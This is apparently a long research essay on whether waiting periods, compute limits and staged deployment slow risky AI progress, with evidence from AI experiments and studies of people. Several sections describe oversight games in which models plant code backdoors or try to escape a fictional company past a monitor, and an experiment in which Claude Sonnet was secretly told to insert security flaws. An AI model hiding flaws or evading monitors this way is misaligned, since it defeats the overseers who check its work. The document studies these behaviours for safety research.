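|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for the public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference on these requests, presumably because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. Blue may be useful for more ordinary defensive work, but for advanced work nearly all the extra access comes with Red. OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into services for their own customers, so it has to trust those companies to keep out the wrong people.

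Anthropic later became more cautious. In his November essay, Amodei announced that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no set end date, and Anthropic itself decides when the filters have improved enough.

### When the news gets out first

Restricting a model doesn't help much if attackers learn about the flaws another way. In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21.

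Word had leaked before the fixes were in place, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by October 26 attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys. Nobody had reported mass attacks by then.

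Defenders lost part of their head start because of the leak, but they still had emergency measures that didn't depend on secrecy. Those measures would be hard to repeat every week. Anthropic's November backlog contains up to 4,458 flaws that maintainers know about and may not have fixed. If each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking in any month, an average of four or five would leak each month.

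### What continues inside the company

Even if filters and secrecy worked perfectly, the developer could still use its own model. Anthropic was using an early Mythos Preview in February, two months before any partner had it, and kept using the model throughout the restriction. Anthropic estimates that Claude took on a fast-growing share of the company's AI research over the same months, so keeping Mythos from the public evidently didn't stop that growth.

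Holding back a release could even speed up capability research. In Larsen and Dean's example, if a hold on new models left a third of the customers' compute idle and the company moved it to capability research, that research's share of all compute would rise from 64% to about 70%. In the longer run, lost sales would leave less money for chips, which would tend to slow research.

Holding back a release also keeps rivals from seeing how capable the newest models are, which lengthens the lag that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

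Staged deployment is therefore a sensible way to protect the public from misuse, but a poor way to slow AI that builds better AI. To slow that, a government would need to limit compute or training, but such limits are harder to check and also have loopholes.

| | Compute limits | Staged training | Staged deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it slows | Experiments and training runs | The next training step, or the use of new models in AI research | Use by people outside the company |
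| What inspectors must observe | All the company's chips, and the purpose of each job | When each model finishes training, who uses it for research, and its test results or safety case | Who has access, and whether the filters work |
| Estimated delay | About a year from Larsen and Dean's 15% cap; a takeoff about six times as long from a tenfold cut, in the AI Futures Project's simulations | Full automation of AI research comes about two weeks later with a 14-day wait and two months later with a 60-to-90-day wait, by Lifland's estimates | Public access came 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 13 days after the preview of GPT-5.6; probably little delay inside the company |
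| What people can do with the time | Safety research, and negotiating something more durable | Securing and testing models before the next step | Fixing software, improving filters and learning from early users |
| Main leak | Better algorithms, which get more from each chip | Small upgrades that escape the wait, and models that recognise tests | The company's own use of the model for research |

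## Experiments on AI systems trained or overseen in smaller steps

Compute limits, waiting periods and staged deployment would all make AI advance in smaller or slower steps. Researchers can test part of the reasoning behind these measures by training copies of the same model in different ways and comparing the results. These experiments are relevant to the third link in the case for a limit, that the time gained improves values or decisions. They vary the size of a step or the number of checks, but none varies the time between steps, so they can't show what waiting does by itself.

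### Overseeing a stronger model

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how an overseer's chance of success depends on how much stronger the other model is. It pits up to 14 language models against each other in four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini".

They scored the models with Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. A player whose rating is G points below the opponent's wins with probability

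1 / (1 + 10^(G/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points lower than its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%. Each model had separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in every game, plus a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

| Game | What happens | Guard's estimated success when Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher |
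|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two debaters argue for opposite answers and picks one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a flaw in a program, and a reviewer tries to spot it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get half the debates right, so the result for Debate is hardly better than chance.

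Engels and colleagues estimated these rates rather than observing them directly. They fitted lines to the results of single games, then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. For every game they used the number of steps that gave the best result. The strongest and weakest models they tested were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 lies outside their data. The researchers also told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model that misbehaves without being told to might act differently.

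In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. The working backdoors that stronger models wrote were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

### When splitting a gap helps

If an overseer fails independently with probability f at each step, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − f)^n. Suppose an overseer would succeed 60% of the time across one large gap, and a developer splits that gap into four steps. The chain succeeds 81% of the time if the failure rate per step is 5%, 66% if it is 10%, and 52% if it is 15%. When failures are rare, splitting helps only if the risk of a step falls more than proportionally with its size. The same condition applies to an agent that upgrades itself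 in stages.

The Elo formula shows when this happens. In the simplest case that Engels and colleagues consider, both sides' ratings in the game rise point for point with their general ratings. Let a be the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini, for example because hiding a flaw is harder than finding one. A general gap of 400 points in n steps then gives the Guard an overall chance of

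[1 + 10^((400/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

| Guard's advantage at equal capability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

A Guard with no advantage loses half its games even against an equal opponent, so each extra step adds another game that it has at least a 50% chance of losing. When the Guard has an advantage, splitting the capability gap into two steps helps a little, but splitting it into ten makes the Guard less likely to succeed. Using a game that favours the Guard more strongly helps far more than changing the number of steps.

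Small steps matter more when the gap is large. If the gap is 1,200 points and the Guard's advantage is 800, oversight succeeds 9% of the time in a single step and 83% of the time when the gap is split into six steps. The calculation therefore supports crossing a large gap gradually, provided the checks favour the overseer at every step.

Human overseers may find it hard to keep such an advantage. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and help from a GPT-4 model that answered 75% of them correctly. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

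Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment whose results had been more hopeful. People had probably done well in it partly because they knew things the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, so a later step in capability could be riskier than an earlier one of the same size.

Engels and colleagues include time in only one place in their calculations. If each new generation brings a probability p of permanently losing control, and generations arrive every τ years, the chance of still being in control falls to half after τ × ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p) years. With p at 10%, that takes about 6.6 generations, which is 6.6 years if they arrive annually and 1.6 years if they arrive quarterly. Because the risk comes with each generation, slowing down only postpones the loss of control unless people use the extra time to reduce p.

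### Training through intermediate models

Overseers can also pass on their judgement by training the stronger model. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, including the incorrect ones. The stronger model often did better than the weaker one.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains how researchers score a strong model trained by a weak teacher. They compare this student with the teacher and with a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

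Burns and colleagues also tried smaller steps, placing two models of intermediate size between the weakest model and the strongest. Each intermediate model learned from the one below it and taught the one above. This worked better on chess puzzles than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all on predicting which answers people prefer, which is the closest of the three to learning values.

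Splitting a wide gap into smaller steps can help when students recover a smaller share of the gap as it widens. This happened in chess but not on the other tasks, which fits the difference in results.

A later paper, *EnsemW2S* (2025), improved the teacher by combining several weak models. When GPT-2 Medium taught GPT-2 Large, the student outperformed a copy of itself trained on correct answers. But when the smallest GPT-2 taught GPT-2 XL or anything larger, making the teacher more accurate didn't improve the student. Some gaps between teacher and student may therefore be too wide for better teaching alone to bridge, though this result doesn't show whether intermediate models would help.

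### Measuring how far a model has moved

Research on training needs a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer x with probability P(x), and the retrained model gives it with probability Q(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain request 90% of the time. If it now refuses 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.037. If it now refuses 50% of the time, the change is four times as large, but the divergence is 0.37, ten times as large.

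This makes it risky to compare each version only with the one before. A developer who let the refusal rate fall from 90% to 50% in four equal steps would see a divergence below 0.04 at each step, but the final model would diverge from the original by 0.37. As with Brennan's small enhancements over many generations, each step can look acceptable while the total change is large.

Distance matters because developers train models towards imperfect targets. A common target is a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the predicted rating, but people's true opinion of the answers improves only for a while and then often gets worse.

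Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models to imitate it. When they picked whichever of many answers a smaller reward model scored highest, the gold score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. The formula has no term for speed, so reaching the same d more slowly would give the same gold score if the reward model stayed the same.

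In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeatedly retraining the reward model and then training against the new version reduced over-optimisation from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable method, though it left less room for improvement. These results support checking the target several times during training, at least in a simulation where another AI model stands in for human judgement.

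### Does distance predict forgetting?

Training a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching the same skill. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself. The researchers taught a small Qwen model mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

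Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so it tends to find a solution close to that starting point. Imitation can train the model towards answers it would almost never have given. In a toy image task, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the model's weights had changed. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

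They also changed the distance deliberately. For the toy task, they worked out which set of correct labels would move the model least and trained it to imitate those labels. This model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The result is better evidence that distance causes forgetting than the correlation is, but only for a toy task.

Later results show a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence sometimes went with less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The paper suggests that this preservation may help explain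 forgetting where KL divergence doesn't fully predict it.

One reason for the mixed results may be where researchers measure the divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on how far the model has moved on the old task. Keeping the model close to the original on the new task protects its performance on the old one only if the two tasks are similar enough. This is a serious gap for AI safety because a developer can easily measure how much a coding agent has changed on coding problems, but the worry is about situations nobody has tested, such as a chance to take over other people's computers.

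Developers can also add a penalty for KL divergence during training, with uneven results. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), teaching a three-billion-parameter Qwen model invented news stories cut its mathematics score from 37 to 24. With the penalty, the score fell only to 36, but the model learned less of the news. In a related seven-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 50 to 24 without the penalty and to 28 with it.

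### Large and small steps to the same result

The experiments that come closest to comparing fast and slow change vary the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves a model. Researchers can train one copy of a model in large steps and another in small ones, stop both when they have learned the new task equally well, and compare what each has lost.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) compared larger and smaller training steps in four models of about a billion parameters each. When the models fit the new training data equally well, those trained in larger steps did worse on six tests of general ability. Their internal representations had also moved further from those of the original models.

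The explanation is another form of the condition for splitting a gap. Rofin and colleagues found that, in single updates early in training, doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the disturbance to the representations but less than doubled the learning. Suppose a small step brings one unit of learning and one of disturbance, while a step twice as large brings 1.6 units of learning and two of disturbance. Learning eight units then takes either eight small steps, with eight units of disturbance, or five large steps, with ten.

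In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in tiny models that learned English and then Spanish. Among models equally good at Spanish, those trained in smaller steps had forgotten less English. Below a certain learning rate, though, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

They also found a way to train fast without much forgetting. Before teaching the model Spanish, they had it write text like the material it had first learned from, then mixed this text into the new training data to protect the old ability directly. Neither this method nor gentle training fully protects a small model that has already stored about as much as it can, because it has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

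Training in smaller steps can help larger models keep substantially more of their earlier abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, taught tool use to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities.

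Joshi and colleagues use this to dispute part of the account in *RL's Razor*. With well-chosen settings, plain imitation retained old abilities about as well as a method that trains on the model's own answers. The tests included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, so they covered some behaviour that people would count as values. Much of the apparent difference between methods came from choosing settings only by their score on the new task. A company competing for the top score would choose settings the same way, and could lose nine points of earlier ability to gain one point on the new task.

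A method can also adjust the size of the steps during training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) ties the learning rate to how badly the model is currently doing on its training data. Across six combinations of models and tasks, standard fine-tuning lowered scores on general tests by a total of 61.9 points, whereas this method lowered them by 3.9 and performed competitively on the new tasks.

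These results are good evidence that smaller training steps preserve more of what a model already has, but weak evidence for making companies wait. A run with small steps needs more updates, but a company with more chips could finish it in the same number of days. Nobody reflects between updates, and a three-month pause between two large updates would not make either one smaller. The models in each comparison also end up equal on one narrow task rather than in general capability.

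### Putting a price on gaining power

Another approach restrains an agent's individual actions rather than its training steps. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Suppose an agent filing invoices finds an administrator's password. Using the password might save a few minutes, but it would also make the agent more able to delete records, send money or read private mail. The agent is penalised for that extra power even if it isn't trying to do any of these things.

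For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at that goal after action a, and Qᵢ(a₀) is how well it could do after a safe default such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| over all the goals, scaled and multiplied by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent is. The agent subtracts this penalty from its reward. Losing power is penalised as much as gaining it, so the agent has less reason to hold on to particular abilities.

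This penalises capability gains rather than capping them, so the agent will still make a large gain if the reward outweighs the penalty. Splitting a gain into ten equal parts leaves the total penalty about the same, whereas a fixed limit per action would let the agent take all ten parts if each were within the limit.

The method requires someone to calculate the Q values and choose λ, which is impractical for a modern language model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. It penalises an action if the overseers score it very differently from the safe default. This version no longer measures power itself, so it restrains a gain in power only if that gain changes the overseers' scores.

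Their system also adjusts its own caution after every action:

λ(next) = λ + η(loss − target).

Here the loss is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 if it didn't, the target is the acceptable rate of harm, and η is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the caution added by one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target, even if someone chooses the situations to cause trouble.

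The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to put a security flaw into the most thorough one. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each instance saw only four other files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
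|---|---|---|
| Always the one with the least effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the one with the most effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to its targets, but at the cautious 5% target it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the least effort from the most. The loss was smaller in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a target of 15%, oversight lowered the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight.

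The guarantee depends on finding out soon after each action whether it did harm. The controller also becomes stricter only after failures have been detected, and at the 5% target, 15 flawed solutions out of 300 got through. Overman and Bayati accept that this makes the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes, which are the main reason people want to limit capability gains.

### Following values through training and across generations

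Most experiments on forgetting measure abilities such as mathematics, but a few measure something closer to values. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models to be safe and then trained them on school mathematics, sometimes gently and sometimes aggressively. Scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as the models moved further from their starting point, though larger models lost less.

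*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can shift a model's alignment further as training continues. Much of the shift can appear by the time the model has learned its task, so stopping early is unlikely to prevent it. A KL penalty generally reduced both harmful and beneficial shifts, so it can preserve bad values as well as good ones.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked, through the later stages of training, how often Llama and Qwen models took a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on topics such as climate change. This kind of record can show when a value changed, but only within one model's training.

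Evidence across model generations is much more limited. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people. The advanced models clustered in a narrow region outside the usual range of human values. Stimulation, self-direction and hedonism stood out in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later GPT-4.1.

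That similarity is weak evidence about whether gradual change preserves values. Developers choose training data and target behaviour anew for each model, so two generations can be similar because the company chose the same targets for both. Companies also don't decide at random how large the jump between models will be. And a model's survey answers may not predict how it acts, for example when it has a stolen password.

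Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that develops two series of successive models to the same general capability, one on a fast schedule and one on a slow schedule, and then compares their values. Such an experiment would have to keep the size of the steps and the number of checks the same in both series, with one team waiting longer between steps. If the slower team also ran more checks, nobody could tell whether the extra checks or the extra time had helped.

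Companies could collect useful data without running that experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It proposes tracking, among other things, how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions or safeguards, and which errors human reviewers missed. If several companies recorded these for every new model, along with the size of the capability jump and the months since the previous model, outsiders could at least check whether the gap widens more after large jumps or after short intervals.

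## Experiments and field studies on people

Psychologists can easily vary how long people think before they act, whereas experiments on AI models haven't varied the time between steps. Governments have run something like field experiments by making people wait for a handgun or earn a driving licence in stages. Most of this research bears on the third link, that reflection improves values or decisions. Hardly any of it involves people whose abilities have grown, so it applies to enhanced people mainly by analogy.

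### Ten seconds to decide

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people are more generous when they decide quickly. In their game, four strangers each chose how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each dollar returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it. The group earned most if everyone gave everything, but each player earned most by giving nothing. Some players had to choose within ten seconds and others had to wait at least that long. The hurried players seemed to give more. The researchers suggested that daily life makes cooperation a habit, and that people who stop to think realise they can earn more by being selfish in an anonymous game they will play only once.

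Hurrying people probably doesn't make them more generous. If it did, that would be an argument against giving people more time. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, after Rand had advised on the design. The hurried players gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than the delayed ones, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more.

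The original analysis left out everyone who broke the time limit. In the replication, 66% of the hurried players took too long, while only 7.5% of the delayed players answered too soon. Leaving all of them out makes the hurried players look 10.4 points more generous. A gap of about that size can appear even if the time limit changes nobody's choice. Suppose the quickest third of people give 72% of their money and everyone else gives 57%, whatever the instructions. The delayed group keeps nearly all its members and averages 62%, while the hurried group keeps only its quickest third and averages 72%.

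Because so many people ignored the time limit, the full comparison might understate a real effect. Still, the instructions did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried players averaged about 13 seconds and delayed players about 28. The extra time made no visible difference to generosity. But fifteen more seconds is very little, and the players had no new arguments to consider and nobody to talk to.

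### A weekend of deliberation

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants got briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked. They discussed the issues in groups of about 13 with trained moderators, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people only filled in the questionnaires.

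Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and by the end of the weekend their average ratings had moved closer on 22 of them. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly.

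The control group had the same weeks to think about the same questions, and its views hardly changed, so time alone had very little effect. Information alone may not do much either. In earlier events of this kind, people who received the information without the discussions changed their minds little or not at all. This matters for the second link, because a delay might leave everyone's views unchanged if nobody organises such discussions.

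Most of the change also faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) turned the participants' answers on the 26 proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
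| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Nearly three-quarters of the shift on immigration was gone after ten months. More of the shift on health remained, but it was small to begin with. Once the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear. The warmer feelings towards the other party also faded.

A year after the weekend, 59.5% of participants planned to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group. However, the two groups had differed from the start. The control group was more conservative, and the share of its members with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher. The researchers adjusted for such differences and still found an effect. But they estimated that the change in participants' policy views over the weekend raised the chance of a vote for Biden by only about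 two percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference probably came from something else.

It's also unclear whether the new views were better, since two parties can move closer together and both be wrong. Knowledge is easier to judge because factual questions have right answers. Right after the weekend, participants were no better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress, but ten months later they had improved. They also followed the election campaign more closely than the control group did. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made them more engaged citizens.

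They add that the fading doesn't matter much if a government consults people while the arguments are still fresh in their minds. The same would apply to a pause in AI development. If the pause produced a thoughtful public debate but no decisions, little of the benefit might be left a year later.

### Waiting to collect a gun

A waiting period for handguns works much like Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI models. The buyer has chosen the gun but can't take it home for some days. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses every change in the states' waiting periods since 1970 to estimate that they reduce gun homicides by roughly 17%. For gun suicides, *Achieving health equity in US suicides* cites an estimated fall of 7% to 11%, or 22 to 35 fewer a year in the average state.

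States choose their own laws, so a state that adopts a waiting period may be changing in other ways too. The researchers therefore ran a second test using a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states but not others. *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017) reports that gun homicides fell by 17% in this test too, and gun suicides by about 6%.

Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) later cast doubt on these figures in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, which estimated the effects of ten kinds of gun law together, using deaths in all 50 states from 1979 to 2019. States often pass several gun laws at once, so a study of one law can credit it with the effects of the others.

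| Evidence | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| State laws since 1970 | 17% fewer | 7–11% fewer |
| Federal law of 1994 | 17% fewer | about 6% fewer |
| Schell and colleagues | 1% fewer (95% interval: 13% fewer to 14% more) | 2% fewer (95% interval: 9% fewer to 6% more) |

The 17% fall in homicides lies outside the interval that Schell and colleagues give, so the two studies conflict. Schell and colleagues assume from the start that a single law is unlikely to change gun deaths by more than about 20%. This is reasonable, but it pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. Their results are clearer for combinations of laws. The strictest set was associated with 20% fewer gun deaths than the loosest.

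Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in June 2015, allowing a test of what happens when a wait is removed. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* compares trends across states to project what would have happened without the repeal, and estimates that the repeal increased handgun suicides by about 30% over the next four years. This is a large effect, but it comes from a single state, and its p-value of 0.046 is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

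Waiting periods for gun purchases probably prevent some suicides, but their effect on homicides is doubtful. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that waits of two to seven days seem to work best, so longer waits, such as the 14 days some states require, aren't necessarily better.

When a waiting period for guns saves lives, it may do so for reasons other than reflection. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that about 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, a much higher share than for other methods. If 100 people in a crisis couldn't get a gun and all attempted suicide by a method that was fatal half the time, 50 would die instead of 90, even though none of them had reconsidered. Many people may well reconsider during the wait, and police also get more time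 to check buyers, but death counts can't separate these causes. So waiting periods support a limit partly in the way that Persson and Savulescu's example of the deadly virus does, by keeping a dangerous power out of reach.

The comparison with AI is weakest on whether the urge to act fades during the wait. A suicidal crisis or a fit of rage often passes within days, but the commercial pressure on an AI company is just as strong after 14 days as before.

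### Learning to drive in stages

Many places now license young drivers in stages. A learner first drives with an adult, then unsupervised with restrictions on things like night driving and passengers, and finally without restrictions. The stages are meant to let new drivers gain experience where mistakes are less likely to kill anyone.

*Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports that after one such law from 2007, crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17, by 25% among those aged 18 to 20, and by 15% among those aged 25 to 29. The oldest group was too old for the restrictions to matter much, so its decline presumably had other causes, such as safer cars. Relative to that group, crashes fell by about 26% among drivers aged 16 and 17 and by about 12% among those aged 18 to 20. Some of this drop may have occurred because fewer teenagers were driving.

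Results elsewhere are less encouraging for 18-year-olds. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that numerous studies linked strong graduated licensing programmes to fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds. But Scott Masten and colleagues found in 2011 that such programmes were also linked to more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. In most states the stages apply only to people under 18, so some teenagers may wait until they turn 18 to avoid them.

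Suppose 100 teenagers would all start driving at 16, and 3% of new drivers have a serious crash in their first year, whatever their age. On average there will be three such crashes, all at 16. If a new law leads 40 of the teenagers to wait until 18, there will be 1.8 first-year crashes at 16 and 1.2 at 18, so the law delays some crashes without preventing any.

Making people wait until 18 to drive could help if 18-year-olds are more careful beginners than 16-year-olds. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) found little sign that age alone helps with the test. Among 136,643 young people, applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to go through the licensing stages and take lessons, did better on the licensing examinations than applicants aged 18 to 24, who were exempt. People who put off driving may differ in other ways, such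 as whether their family has a car to practise in. Still, if growing older were enough to improve people's driving, the older applicants should have done better.

*Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024) reports that crash rates remain high even for those who go through the stages, and that driver error, especially failure to notice hazards and respond to them, causes 75% of young beginners' crashes. Some states have therefore added compulsory lessons or hours of supervised practice.

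This is evidence for letting people use a new AI model under supervision rather than withholding it for a fixed period. A developer that waits 90 days without touching a model is like the teenager who waits until 18. The comparison is limited, though, because a beginner's crash harms a few people, and licensing officials already know what good driving looks like.

### Giving people more power

People who fear that power will grow faster than judgement often also fear that power corrupts judgement. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues studied this with a game in which leaders decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could choose to earn more by reducing the group's total. The researchers varied each leader's number of followers and freedom to choose. Leaders with more power took more for themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but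 honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

This is some evidence that a gain in power can by itself make people behave worse, but weaker evidence that it changes their values. Power can bring larger temptations, and a person who would always have taken a large enough bribe looks honest until somebody offers one. The leaders also played for modest sums, with no courts or voters to answer to.

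The experiment tests whether the problem a speed limit is meant to solve exists. It can't show that a limit would solve it, because it didn't compare leaders who gained power suddenly with leaders who gained the same power gradually. If larger temptations explain the result, gaining power slowly would only postpone the bad behaviour, and outside checks would help more.

### Stimulants and the quality of effort

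Harris argued that better thinking is one of the few reliable ways to improve morals. Existing drugs are a poor test of that argument because they don't clearly improve thinking in healthy people. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 three stimulants that students and office workers take to perform better: methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Each person took one dose of each drug and a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which one was given in each session.

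In each session, participants packed imaginary knapsacks, trying to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag could carry. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and the items are one of 6 kilograms worth $66 and two of 5 kilograms worth $50 each. Somebody who starts with the best value per kilogram takes the $66 item and has no room for anything else, although the two $50 items together are worth $100. Harder versions require a systematic search through many combinations.

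On the drugs, people tried harder and did slightly worse. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They moved items in and out of the bag more often with methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, but with all three drugs each move added less value on average. The drop was equivalent to making the problems 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. The chance of finding the best answer, about 50%, didn't change significantly, but the average value of the bags fell slightly.

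Bowman and colleagues attribute this to people choosing more randomly. When people were on a drug, the first full bag they tried had less in common with the best one. Those whose moves were unusually productive with the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. A drug could therefore harm the judgement of the people others most rely on to judge well.

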